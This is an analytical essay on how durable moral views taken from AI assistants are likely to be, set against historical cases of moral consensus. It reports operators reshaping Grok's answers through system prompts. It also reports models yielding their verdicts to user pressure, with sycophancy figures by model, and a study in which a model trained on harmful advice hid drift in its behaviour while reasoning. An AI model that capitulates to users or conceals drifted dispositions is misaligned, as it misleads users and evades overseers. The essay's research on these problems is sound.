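As the effects of persuasion fade, people whom a campaign has talked out of a moral view will mostly drift back to it, even if nobody answers the campaign's arguments. But if they first took the view from an AI, that earlier change may fade too. Lyu and colleagues followed their participants for only two weeks after the conversations, too short a time to tell much about what remains after a year. Participants in the policy experiments also probably had an earlier opinion to return to. Someone who had never thought about choosing embryos for height before asking an assistant would not, so it is hard to predict what they would think once the assistant's influence wore off.

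Repeated conversations could make up for the fading. Suppose each conversation moves a person 13 points, 40% of any change survives each month, and the effects add up. With one conversation a month, the shift would eventually be about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. Nobody yet knows whether the effects add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question to future research. If they do, a long contest will depend heavily on who talks to people more often, which puts campaigners at a disadvantage. The researchers paid their participants, and few people would spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot unpaid. Hundreds of millions of people already open an assistant every week without being paid, so the companies that run the assistants have access that campaigners lack.

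### Changes in what the assistants say

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how fast a company can change an assistant's answers. A company can rewrite the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation, without retraining the model. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. With the prompt from May 2025, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. By 6 July xAI had instructed it to be "politically incorrect", and it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. On 8 July it said there were potentially infinite genders, but by 11 July it said there were only two.

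Some changes to Grok followed Musk's own complaints. According to the public radio station WUSF (2025), Musk promised to "fix that by morning" when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and the answer then changed to low fertility rates.

xAI found it easier to change Grok's answers than to control them. By 11 July more than half had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). Earlier that month Grok had praised Hitler, and xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction for a time. In May a single employee had added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the system prompt, and Grok repeated the idea in public before xAI removed it. A version of Grok for businesses, which ran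 without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, so the slant seems to have come from the instructions and not from training.

Two cases from 2026 are less clear. In March, the Fox News article *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reported on the launch of Grok 4.20. It describes screenshots Musk posted, in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land. ChatGPT and Claude answered yes, and Gemini called the matter complex. Musk was advertising a contested moral answer as a product feature, though the screenshots don't show that earlier versions of Grok had answered differently.

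The other case concerns America.gov, a chatbot that the US government launched on 29 September. On its first day it told users that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election, which contradicted President Trump. When asked the same question the next day, it said that it did not comment on past elections. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, and that the chatbot still contradicted Trump about inflation. The election question was factual, but a government could just as quickly stop its own chatbot from answering questions about interrogation.

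Grok may be unusual. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots tested with political quizzes, only Grok had changed much in response to politics in Washington.

Companies also update models without renaming them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025. In August, undesirable behaviours in its conversations outnumbered desirable ones by about ten to one. In October, desirable behaviours outnumbered undesirable ones by about the same ratio. This change was an improvement, but updating a model under the same name could also make it worse.

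AI models' moral verdicts seem fairly steady over time. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude's answers matched 97.5% to 98.8% of the time when researchers resent identical prompts two to four weeks later. A GPT model's answers matched only 85.6% of the time over a few days. In one case, moral answers drifted although the model's recorded name had not changed, and the researchers could not tell why.

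Political judgments moved further in the weeks before the midterm elections of November 2026. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that the scores Gemini and Claude models gave to a president's actions shifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average over 25 days. These models differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points on any single day, so switching assistants would have changed the scores more than waiting a month.

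A change in an assistant's behaviour can also stay hidden for a while. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a small model that was trained on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested on other subjects, such as whether it would seek more power than its task required. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, as it normally did, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. But when Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Operators sometimes turn reasoning down to save money, so an assistant's behaviour could shift well after the training that caused the problem.

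An instruction reaches every user at once and keeps working until someone removes it, while the effect of an argument fades. Grok's history is good evidence for the fifth premise because the change came without any crisis, and at one point a single employee was enough to make it. It is weaker evidence about how much such a change matters, since the reporters tested Grok's answers and not its users' opinions.

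### Assistants that give way

Even if a company changes nothing, users can get different verdicts by telling a story differently or by arguing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They altered the wording but kept the conflict the same. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about what the models' randomness would produce. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of them.

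In one post, a man asked whether he was in the wrong for questioning his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to give her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him.

How the researchers prompted the models mattered even more. When they asked the models to choose from a list of verdicts, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases. When they supplied only the story, as an ordinary user might, the figure was 9.2%, and the models mostly offered support and practical advice. Tests that ask for a verdict may therefore overstate how often models tell users that they are at fault.

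Those four models are no longer current, but newer ones also change their verdicts under pressure from users. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on 240 moral cases told in the first person. In some conversations the user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently, and in others the user hesitantly disputed the answer without giving a verdict. The figures below, from that paper, show how many percentage points the models' verdicts moved compared with matched conversations without the pressure.

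| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User hesitantly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely than Sonnet 4.6 to yield to users who stated an opinion, but less likely to yield to those who only expressed doubt. An upgrade can therefore change which users get an assistant to revise its answers, even if its default answers stay the same.

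*SPINE* (2026) found that every model it tested gave up its position more often as pressure continued over more turns. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 held out best among the commercial models. The models resisted unethical requests better than false factual assumptions.

An assistant is sometimes right to change its answer when a user objects. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) argues that researchers should separate healthy revision from capitulation. For example, if a user points out that the police may be holding the wrong man, the assistant should reconsider its answer.

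Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models can tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving reasons. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers under helpful pressure and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers under misleading pressure. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%, so misleading pressure worked about as well as helpful pressure.

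That result is less damning than it looks, because before any pressure the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time on two-option questions, about the rate expected from chance. If the models could not identify the benchmark's answers as better, they could not identify pressure towards those answers as helpful. The models also varied widely under misleading pressure. GPT-4o abandoned 13% of its moral answers that had matched the benchmark, and the smaller GPT-4o mini abandoned 68%.

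An advisor like this could steady its users against a campaign, though less well if it often gives way to them. In the earlier example, half of the people won over by the torture campaign ask an assistant each week and change back, which holds opposition at 83%. People who have just changed sides are likely to tell the assistant what they now think. If it gives way to 38% of them, roughly the figure for GPT-5 mini, only 31% of those won over change back each week, and opposition settles at 76%. If it gives way to 5%, opposition stays at about 83%. The agreement survives in both cases because the assistant gives way in separate conversations and never to everyone at once.

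An assistant's judgment about torture would probably change less often than this, because its consistency depends on the question. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, verdicts that blamed the other person changed 8.9% of the time, compared with 54% for verdicts that blamed nobody. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), in which models judged moral cases after reading a narrative, also found that judgments about plain physical harm or dishonesty stayed comparatively stable. Assistants are therefore least reliable on contested questions, where users most need steady advice.

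A skilful campaign would try to make a clear question look contested. It might encourage people to ask an AI assistant whether a mother whose son is on the next train would be wrong to want the prisoner to talk, rather than whether torture is wrong. It could then circulate whichever wording gets the most sympathetic answer, with a screenshot of the answer, so that even people who never asked the assistant would see it appear to take the campaign's side.

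### When a moral view becomes costly

People can usually agree with a moral view without giving anything up. A man might accept an assistant's opinion that adult children should look after frail parents while his own parents are still healthy. Then his mother has a stroke, and keeping to the view would mean giving up his job. He now has a motive to find it mistaken. If he asks the assistant again, he will probably tell the story from his own side and state his opinion firmly, and some models would shift their answers towards it.

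AI can persuade people to act, at least when acting takes little effort. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and email address. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

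The conversations that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though with so few combinations the true correlation could be moderate, as high as about 0.5. It is more telling that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. The AI was better at getting people to act on a view they already held than on one it had just given them. If moral advice works the same way, many people who take a view from an assistant will not act on it.

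Such an effect can fade within months. In the experiment that included professional canvassers, some participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a canvasser. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on the amount donated.

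Giving a signature or a few pence is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a job, and Hackenburg and colleagues call for studies of behaviour with higher stakes, such as vaccination. These experiments also measured whether an AI could get people to make a small sacrifice, not whether people would keep a view it had given them when acting on that view required a larger one. To test that, researchers could use AI advice to lead some people to a view, such as that someone who receives a bonus for shared work should split it with their partner, and let others reach the same view by themselves. A month later, they would give everyone a real bonus, £2 for some and £100 for others. If the people who had taken advice were as generous as the rest with £2 but much less generous with £100, their view would be more brittle.

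In the second study by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice influenced people more than generous advice did. A campaign telling people they may stop making a sacrifice could therefore persuade them more easily than the assistant did when it first recommended the sacrifice.

An emergency makes a moral view harder for everyone to hold at once and leaves little time to think. American opinion on torture after the attacks of September 2001 is the nearest real case. In the week after the station bombing, unusually many frightened people would ask their assistants about torture, and the government would have an unusually strong reason to press the companies for a different answer. If parliament voted within days, a shift in opinion that would mostly disappear by the following year could be enough for the campaigners to get torture legalised, and the law would stay in force until a later parliament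 repealed it.

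## What past moral consensuses suggest

No society has yet formed a moral consensus through AI advice and then come under pressure to abandon it. The nearest evidence comes from moral agreements that people reached in other ways and later lost or kept. Four questions help compare these cases: how many people agreed, what evidence from before the pressure began suggests they did not understand the reasons for their view, what the pressure was, and how far and fast opinion then moved.

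### Soviet ideology

Almost everyone in the Soviet Union and its allies appeared to agree with communist ideology. Meetings ended in unanimous votes, and university students in every subject took courses in Marxism-Leninism. LZT Thüringen, a public body for political education in eastern Germany, reports that in 1989 about 2.3 million East Germans, almost 80% of those aged 14 to 25, belonged to the only youth organisation the state allowed.

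Membership figures are weak evidence of belief, and almost nobody was measuring belief. The Soviet Union had no national polling centre until December 1987, according to *The Memory of Perestroika Remains a Serious Trauma for Russia* (Volkov, 2025). Czechoslovakia did run polls, but the official bulletin of results reminded researchers not to show it even to their friends (Kuran, 1991). Kuran's paper, *Now out of Never*, applies the idea of preference falsification to the revolutions of 1989. It argues that by hiding their dislike of communist rule, East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. At Kuran's request, a German polling institute asked East Germans in early 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

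If Kuran is right, many of these people had no belief in communism to lose and could have explained what was wrong with it. Mill's argument is about people who sincerely hold an opinion, so the revolutions of 1989 are poor evidence for it.

In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More*, the anthropologist Yurchak (2005) describes people closer to the ones Mill had in mind. The young Russians in the book repeated the official formulas at meetings because the occasion required it, paid little attention to what the words meant, and got on with their own lives. Yurchak calls this "being vnye", from the Russian for "outside", because they neither supported the system nor opposed it. Platt and Nathans (2011), in *Socialist in Form, Indeterminate in Content*, say official language had been "hollowed out from within".

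Platt and Nathans find an early example in Natalia Baranskaia's short story "A Week Like Any Other", published in 1969. Its narrator, Olga, works in a plastics laboratory. When the women there receive a government survey about why they don't have children, they start to argue about whether any Soviet woman would have a baby for the good of the nation. Olga strikes a pose and says she had both of hers purely for reasons of state, then challenges her colleagues to beat her in quantity and quality of production. Later, at a compulsory political seminar she hasn't prepared for, she strings together phrases about "contradictions" and offers drunkenness as an example. The story is fiction, but Baranskaia wrote it twenty years before the Soviet collapse, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. Platt and Nathans add that Olga is still uncomfortable with the gap between official words and her own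 life, which the people Yurchak describes, a decade or so later, thought was normal.

The pressure came from Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, which allowed people to publish and read things the state had banned, and from the shops emptying at the same time.

The effect of the new reading fits Mill fairly well. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, who reviewed Yurchak's book for the London Review of Books in 2006, highlights its accounts of people who had partly believed in the system and then had a sudden "break of consciousness", usually while reading something newly available. Opinion could also move fast in polls. Levada reports in *Civic Culture* that the share of Soviet citizens who named Stalin and his legacy as the main cause of the country's problems rose from 13% in 1988 to 35% in 1989. But much of what people were reading was true. A person who stops admiring Stalin after learning about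 the labour camps is responding to good evidence, whereas Mill warned about beliefs that give way to weak arguments. Levada also points out that blaming Stalin conveniently spared the rest of the system, so people did not at first criticise the central doctrine.

Shortages probably mattered at least as much. Volkov describes a January 1989 survey in which about half of respondents said full shelves would count as real improvement, about half said stable prices, and only a quarter said free speech. That autumn, 73% of people in the Russian republic said they often or constantly saw shortages of basic food. Gorbachev's approval rating there fell from 49% in December 1989 to 9% at the end of 1991. Approval of a leader is different from belief in a doctrine, but Soviet socialism had promised to provide for everyone, and people could see in the shops that it hadn't. Someone who fully understood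 the case for socialism might have given it up just as quickly.

Fitzpatrick objected that a change in how people used language could not have brought down a state by itself. Yurchak replied that his book was about why nobody expected the collapse, not what caused it. Platt and Nathans think this distinction fails, because the conditions that make a collapse possible are part of its explanation. They connect the ideology's empty formulas to absenteeism, drinking at work, and general indifference to fixing the economy. This resembles Mill's claim that a dead belief stops affecting what people do. If they are right, the ideology's weakness did gradual damage through millions of people who didn't care whether the factory met its targets, long before anyone argued against the ideology in public.

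### The East Germans who kept believing

One part of communist teaching survived the collapse. Since 1991, a large German survey has asked whether socialism is basically a good idea that was badly carried out. Opp's *When Do People Believe in Socialism?* compares people born in East and West Germany across five rounds of the survey, the last in 2010. About 73% of those born in the East agreed, compared with about 43% of those born in the West.

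In the East, the belief's average score stayed between 1.93 and 2.09 on a scale from 0 to 3 in every round, although Opp had expected it to fall once the state stopped teaching the belief and prominent politicians began to argue against it. People born there in the 1980s, who had spent at most a few years in East German schools, scored about 1.7, compared with about 1.2 for West Germans of the same age. Some of these younger East Germans had presumably learned the belief from their parents.

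This case is awkward for Mill because East Germans learned the belief from a state that punished opposition, yet the belief survived twenty years of open disagreement. The counterexample is imperfect, because most East Germans could watch West German television and had heard socialism criticised for decades.

Opp suggests several reasons why the belief lasted. It has no effect on everyday behaviour, so people don't suffer for being wrong about it. Changing connected ideas is hard work, and disappointment with capitalism gave people a reason not to try. The wording of the question also helps the belief last, because anyone who agrees with it can blame every failure on bad execution. A moral view that people took from an AI assistant and never had to act on might last for the same reasons. Mill would be right to call it a dead dogma, but its lack of influence on conduct would protect it from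 being abandoned.

### Catholic Quebec

In the 1950s Quebec was one of the most religious societies in the Western world. Nearly 88% of the province's Catholics went to Sunday mass in 1957, according to Montreal History's *The Catholic Religion in Québec*. The bishops' own figures, reported in Christianity Today's *Quebec’s Bishops Hope Their Dwindling Church Will Rebound* (1984), put regular attendance at 60% in 1960 and 25% by 1984. The gap between the 1957 and 1960 figures is too large to be explained by a change in attendance alone, so they probably come from different ways of counting. The decline continued, with the share of the population attending at least monthly dropping from 48% in 1986 to 17% in 2011, and weekly attendance is now around 4%, according to The Christian Century's *How Quebec went from one of the most religious societies*.

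As fewer people went to mass, Catholic moral teaching also lost its influence. Women in Quebec had about four children each in the late 1950s and about two by 1970, although Pope Paul VI repeated the Church's ban on contraception in 1968. In 2014 Quebec became the first Canadian province to pass a law letting doctors end the lives of dying patients who ask for it.

It is less clear that people's earlier agreement was shallow. In Vivre ensemble (2012), Louis Rousseau writes that until about 1960 the typical person's beliefs and practices matched a religion inherited through their ethnic group, and that practising it was part of being French Canadian. Someone who accepts the Church's teaching on divorce because French Canadians are Catholic doesn't accept it for the reasons behind it. However, Rousseau warns against imagining that Catholic fervour had continued undisturbed until the years after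 the Second World War. Nobody surveyed people in 1955 about why contraception was wrong, so we don't know how many could have explained why.

The decline did not begin with a campaign against Catholic morality either. During the reforms known as the Quiet Revolution, Quebec's provincial government took over schools, hospitals and welfare services that the Church had run, while television and higher education spread. Many Catholic leaders approved of these changes. Faith Today's *Secularization in la Belle Province* (2017) describes a new generation of clergy and lay people who wanted the Church to play a smaller part in public life. They thought the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops from 1962 to 1965, supported them, and they expected Christianity to do well under the new arrangements.

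Mill would explain this by saying that Quebec's Catholics had gone too long without opponents. But Catholics in the United States lived among a Protestant majority that had disputed their religion for generations, and their attendance fell too, though not as far as Quebec's. Gallup found that most of the American decline came between the 1950s and the 1980s. Having opponents did not prevent it, and whatever caused it probably affected Quebec too.

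Quebec's Catholics kept believing after they stopped going to church. Christianity Today cites a survey of 1,263 Catholic high-school students in the province, of whom only 18% attended regularly but 92% believed in God and 84% believed that Jesus was the Son of God. According to Montreal History, the share of people who called themselves Catholic stayed about the same until at least 2000. *Vers un catholicisme du ressenti ?* (Meunier and Perreault, 2023) finds that this cultural Catholicism, dominant since the 1960s, has been declining only since 2001, partly because new generations have replaced older ones.

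In Quebec, the behaviour changed within about a decade, but the identity lasted another forty years. Mill described a dead dogma as one that people still recite but no longer live by, which fits Quebec in 1984 better than in 1955. A poll of belief alone would have missed most of the change.

### British opposition to slavery after 1833

More than a million people in Britain signed petitions against slavery in 1833, the year Parliament voted to abolish it in most of the empire. Over the next decade it became hard to find a British politician who would defend slavery in principle. Mill took part in what followed.

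British people were soon doing things that were hard to reconcile with their opposition to slavery. In 1846 Parliament voted to phase out the extra duty on slave-grown sugar, so that families could buy cheaper sugar from Cuba and Brazil. Lancashire's mills used mainly cotton picked by slaves in the American South. In 1849 the essayist Thomas Carlyle argued in a magazine that Jamaica's freed people should be compelled to work, and Mill published an angry reply the following month.

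Other evidence suggests that the agreement was still alive. The navy kept a squadron off West Africa to intercept slave ships, even though this was expensive and many sailors died. When some members of Parliament tried to have the squadron withdrawn in 1850, they lost by 232 votes to 154. A few years later, more than half a million British women signed an appeal asking American women to oppose slavery.

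In October 1865, a protest at Morant Bay in Jamaica turned into a revolt. The governor, Edward Eyre, declared martial law, and his forces killed more than 400 people, flogged about 600 and burned about 1,000 homes. George William Gordon, a mixed-race member of the island's assembly, was in Kingston, outside the area under martial law. Eyre had him moved into that area, where a military court condemned him and he was hanged. Mill led a committee that tried to have Eyre prosecuted for murder. Charles Darwin supported it, and its lawyers included James Fitzjames Stephen, who later wrote a book attacking Mill. Carlyle, Charles Dickens and Alfred Tennyson took Eyre's side.

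Eyre never stood trial, because an English grand jury refused to indict him. Turner (2023) notes in *John Stuart Mill* that Mill also lost his seat in Parliament, and that The Times called him an "extreme" man. The election is weak evidence about public feeling on Jamaica, because Mill had annoyed voters in other ways, such as by donating to the campaign of a well-known atheist.

Historians disagree about how to describe the change between 1833 and 1865. Seymour Drescher, in *The Mighty Experiment* (2002), emphasises disappointment. Abolitionists had told the public that free workers would produce sugar more cheaply than slaves, but Jamaica's output fell by more than half after emancipation, and by the 1850s many people in Britain thought the experiment had failed. Richard Huzzey, in *Freedom Burning* (2012), argues that opposition to slavery changed form more than it declined. Once nearly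 everyone claimed to oppose slavery, they argued about what that required, such as whether to tax slave-grown sugar or keep the naval squadron. Politicians later used the cause to justify taking territory in Africa. Being against slavery had never committed most people to racial equality, so a man could sincerely oppose slavery and also defend Eyre.

The two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact, and the squadron vote and the women's appeal fit Huzzey's better. Drescher's still makes the important point that part of the case against slavery was a prediction about sugar, and that part failed when the prediction did. But nobody with any influence proposed bringing slavery back, which suggests that most people's opposition did not depend on the prediction.

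Huzzey's account supports Mill's claim that an undisputed view loses its meaning, since "antislavery" became a word people could attach to almost any policy. But it does not support the claim that such views collapse. The idea that collapsed in 1865 was the wider one that Black Jamaicans deserved the same legal protection as anyone else, which was probably never the majority view in Britain.

### Prohibition

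American Prohibition suggests that long public argument is not enough to make a moral consensus last. Americans had been debating alcohol for most of a century. Maine banned its sale in 1851, women's groups and churches campaigned against it for decades, and brewers and saloon owners paid for replies. By the time the Eighteenth Amendment was ratified in January 1919, each side knew the other's arguments well. Forty-six of the 48 state legislatures eventually approved the amendment. Prohibition took effect in January 1920 and was repealed in December 1933.

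Hardly anyone expected Prohibition to be repealed. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped write the Eighteenth Amendment, said that repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Three years later, when Americans elected delegates to the state conventions that would decide the question, about 73% of the votes went to supporters of repeal.

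The simplest explanation is that the agreement was never as wide as the legislatures made it look. There were no scientific opinion polls in 1919. In 1922 the magazine Literary Digest mailed out ballots, and about six in ten of the people who replied wanted to weaken or repeal the law. Those who replied were not a fair sample, and the magazine's later polls became famous for their errors, but the result makes a solid national consensus unlikely.

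Experience also changed people's minds. Gangsters took over the liquor trade, and in the Depression the government badly needed the tax revenue that alcohol had brought in. A voter who had supported the ban to reduce crime had a good reason to change sides. That voter's belief gave way to evidence that bore directly on it, so the belief was not brittle.

A follower of Mill could point out that Prohibition's supporters made their case less vigorously after 1919. The Anti-Saloon League, the main group behind the amendment, was divided about what to do next. Ernest Cherrington wanted to keep persuading the public, Wayne Wheeler wanted to concentrate on enforcing the law, and Wheeler largely got his way. Someone who reached voting age in 1930 would have heard a lot about police raids and probably less about why drinking was wrong. This neglect of the moral case may have hastened repeal. But more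 lectures on temperance probably would not have saved a law that so many people were breaking. Mill also thought that opposition kept believers thinking about their reasons, and Prohibition's opponents were louder than ever.

National agreement on Prohibition failed within 14 years, but the belief that drinking is wrong survived in communities that lived by it. Mississippi kept its own ban until 1966, and millions of Americans still hold that belief.

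### American opinion on torture after 2001

The opposite case is a norm that people seldom argued about before an emergency tested it. Few Americans had any reason to discuss torture before the attacks of September 2001. The United States had ratified the international convention against it in 1994, and no major politician campaigned to allow it. Pollsters rarely asked about it, so nobody knows how many people opposed it in the month before the attacks, or how many changed their minds in the weeks after.

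Less than a month after the September 11 attacks, 45% of Americans in a national poll said they would be willing to have the government torture known terrorists who had details of future attacks, and 53% said they would not. By January 2005, the share who were willing had fallen to 39%.

In *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009* (2010), Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and colleagues collected the polls and found that a majority of Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even when the question assumed that it would work. Journalists in these years often wrote as if most Americans supported it. A majority in favour appeared only around the middle of 2009, nearly eight years after the September 11 attacks.

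Polls by the Pew Research Center show the same movement. In July 2004, 43% of Americans said that torturing suspected terrorists to gain important information was often or sometimes justified, and 53% said it was rarely or never justified. By November 2009 the figures were 54% and 41%. Fear of another attack had probably eased by then, but former vice-president Dick Cheney was publicly defending the Bush administration's interrogation methods, and torture had become a partisan issue. The emergency weakened the norm against torture less than the long political argument did.

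Even that argument worked slowly. In the station bombing example, the campaign persuaded 10% of its remaining opponents each week. The fall from 53% to 41% over 64 months is a net loss of about 0.4% of opponents a month, roughly a hundred times slower. Some people will have changed sides and changed back, so the argument may have persuaded more people than the net figure suggests. A personalised AI campaign might also work much faster than speeches and television interviews, but nothing in these polls looks like a sudden collapse.

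The agreement was also narrower than it had seemed. In 2004 only 32% said torture was never justified. Most of the others might well have said torture was wrong if asked in general terms, but they allowed exceptions when asked about terrorists with information. A society whose members all got the same short answer from their assistants could contain the same hidden disagreement.

Majority opposition did not stop the government from torturing people. The CIA waterboarded three prisoners in 2002 and 2003, relying on secret legal memos that concluded its methods were not torture. Torture still had a bad reputation, but officials had narrowed the definition, and the public could not object to something it hadn't heard about. In 2015, after the facts were well known, the Senate voted 78 to 21 to limit interrogators to methods in an army manual. Many politicians evidently still opposed torture,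 although public opinion remained about evenly divided.

### The cases side by side

| Case | How wide the agreement was | Earlier signs that it was shallow | Pressure | How fast and how far it moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ideology | Nearly unanimous in public; private belief unknown | Parodies of official language by 1969 | Free publication and food shortages, late 1980s | The state and its official ideology were gone by 1991 |
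| East German belief in socialism | About 73% of those born there | No comparable survey before 1991 | Open criticism and a new economic system | Almost no change by 2010 |
| Catholic teaching in Quebec | 60% to 88% at mass around 1960 | Close ties between religion and ethnic identity | The state took over the Church's services | 25% at mass by 1984; Catholic identity lasted decades longer |
| British opposition to slavery | More than a million petitioners in 1833 | Purchases of slave-grown sugar and cotton | Falling sugar output; revolt in Jamaica in 1865 | Sympathy for freed people weakened; opposition to slavery held |
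| American Prohibition | 46 of 48 state legislatures; public support doubtful | Few, after decades of debate | Organised crime and the Depression | Repealed less than 14 years after taking effect |
| American opposition to torture | 53% in October 2001, when asked about terrorists with information | Little earlier debate | Terrorist attacks, then a dispute between the parties | Opposition fell 12 points between 2004 and 2009 |

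If Mill was right that undisputed opinions give way easily, moral agreements that people argue about should generally last longer than those they don't. These cases do not show that pattern. Americans debated alcohol for decades before banning it, then repealed the ban within 14 years. Few people in Britain openly opposed the consensus against slavery, and it lasted.

It seems to matter more whether people's experience and institutions still supported the view. Soviet citizens lost confidence in a system that could not feed them properly, and American voters lost confidence in Prohibition, which had enriched gangsters. Quebec's Catholics changed their habits when the Church stopped running their schools and hospitals. Belief in socialism as an idea lasted in eastern Germany because no event could easily count against it. On this reading, a consensus formed by AI advice would be most at risk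 when following the advice turned out badly or when people stopped using the assistants, whether or not anyone had argued against it.

### Why these cases prove less than they seem to

Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they aren't a random sample. People write books about moral agreements that collapsed and have little reason to write about ones that are still in place.

Studying only the moral agreements that collapsed can be misleading. Suppose a country has 100 moral agreements, 90 of them shallow. Over a century, one in ten of the shallow agreements collapses and so does one in ten of the others, so shallowness makes no difference. A historian who looks only at the ten collapses will find that nine of the agreements were shallow, and may well conclude that shallowness was the cause.

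The prohibition on sex between adult brothers and sisters has lasted with little argument. Hardly anyone campaigns to lift it, and people often struggle to explain it, as research on moral dumbfounding found. Fear of prison doesn't explain its survival, because revolutionary France removed incest between consenting adults from its criminal code in 1791 and the French still disapprove of it. Disgust and the habits of family life seem to be enough to sustain the norm.

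Researchers could reduce the selection problem by choosing cases before looking at what happened to them. They could take every moral question on which at least 90% of people agreed in a national survey from the 1970s. Readers who didn't know the later results would rate how often people argued about each question in newspapers from the time. The researchers would then check which agreements had lasted. Nobody seems to have done this for the question Mill raised.

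After a collapse, it is easy to find earlier signs that the agreement was shallow and to forget that agreements that survived showed similar signs. Soviet citizens made fun of official slogans, but employees of companies that last also make fun of mission statements. People at the time were usually poor judges of which agreements were weak. Platt and Nathans quote Tomáš Masaryk, who wrote in 1913 that the Austrian empire would continue, for good or ill. Five years later it had broken up, and he was president of Czechoslovakia. The dissident Andrei Amalrik did predict in the late 1960s that the Soviet Union would not survive the century, but he expected a war with China to destroy it.

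The communist cases also differ from AI advice in that those governments punished people who disagreed. A woman who repeated the official line in Leningrad in 1975 may have been protecting her job, whereas people who take an assistant's advice in private have no need to pretend. But many people in 1989 had spent years working out privately what they thought of the government, and this helped them. People who rely on an assistant may not have done the same, so if they lost confidence in it, they might have no considered view of their own to fall back on.

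Some of these collapses were at least partly improvements. Few people would want the Soviet censors back. Until 1964 a married woman in Quebec could not sign a contract without her husband's permission, and the decline of the Church's influence made it easier to change such laws. Turner quotes Mill's view that social improvement has consisted of one accepted custom after another coming to be seen as "universally stigmatized injustice and tyranny". Widely held moral views have often been wrong. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told pollsters they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and by 2021 94% did.

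That agreement took about sixty years to reverse, partly because each new generation met fewer people who would repeat the old arguments. If every American household in 1958 had owned an assistant that gave the majority's view and patiently answered each doubt, the reversal might have taken longer.

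## Whether AI can supply the opposing side

An AI assistant in an American home in 1958 could also have argued privately against the majority's view of interracial marriage. Mill wanted teachers to find a substitute for missing opponents, and AI systems seem well suited to this. They can produce arguments that nobody the user knows would make, and the user can lose an argument to one without risking a friendship. But an AI that argues against its user is playing a part, and Mill preferred to hear arguments from people who believed them.

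### A chatbot designed to disagree

CONSIDER is a web-based prototype that argues against whatever its user believes. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, who described it in May 2026, built it for disputes such as abortion, immigration and war, which many people avoid discussing because they could lose friends or damage their reputation. Other researchers have used chatbots to move people towards the middle of a scale. Hohnen-Ford's team objects that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a question about immigration may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine. They instead base their aim on Mill's view that people can gain from an opponent even if the two sides never agree.

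Suppose a woman who thinks her country should accept more refugees tries it. She picks immigration from a list and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether the navy should turn back small boats. One AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to correct.

A second agent uses that summary to write a profile of an opponent, including his values, the commitments he won't give up, the claims he would make, and his main reason for rejecting her view. He might care most about fairness to families waiting in camps for a legal place, and claim that every successful crossing helps pay for the smugglers' next one.

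A third agent starts arguing with her only after that, using the profile. It asks questions when her position is unclear and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about a fact, such as whether turning boats back prevents drownings, or about what a country owes non-citizens. Afterwards, other agents review the transcript and show her where the two sides agreed, how much uncertainty she admitted, and which moral concerns came up most.

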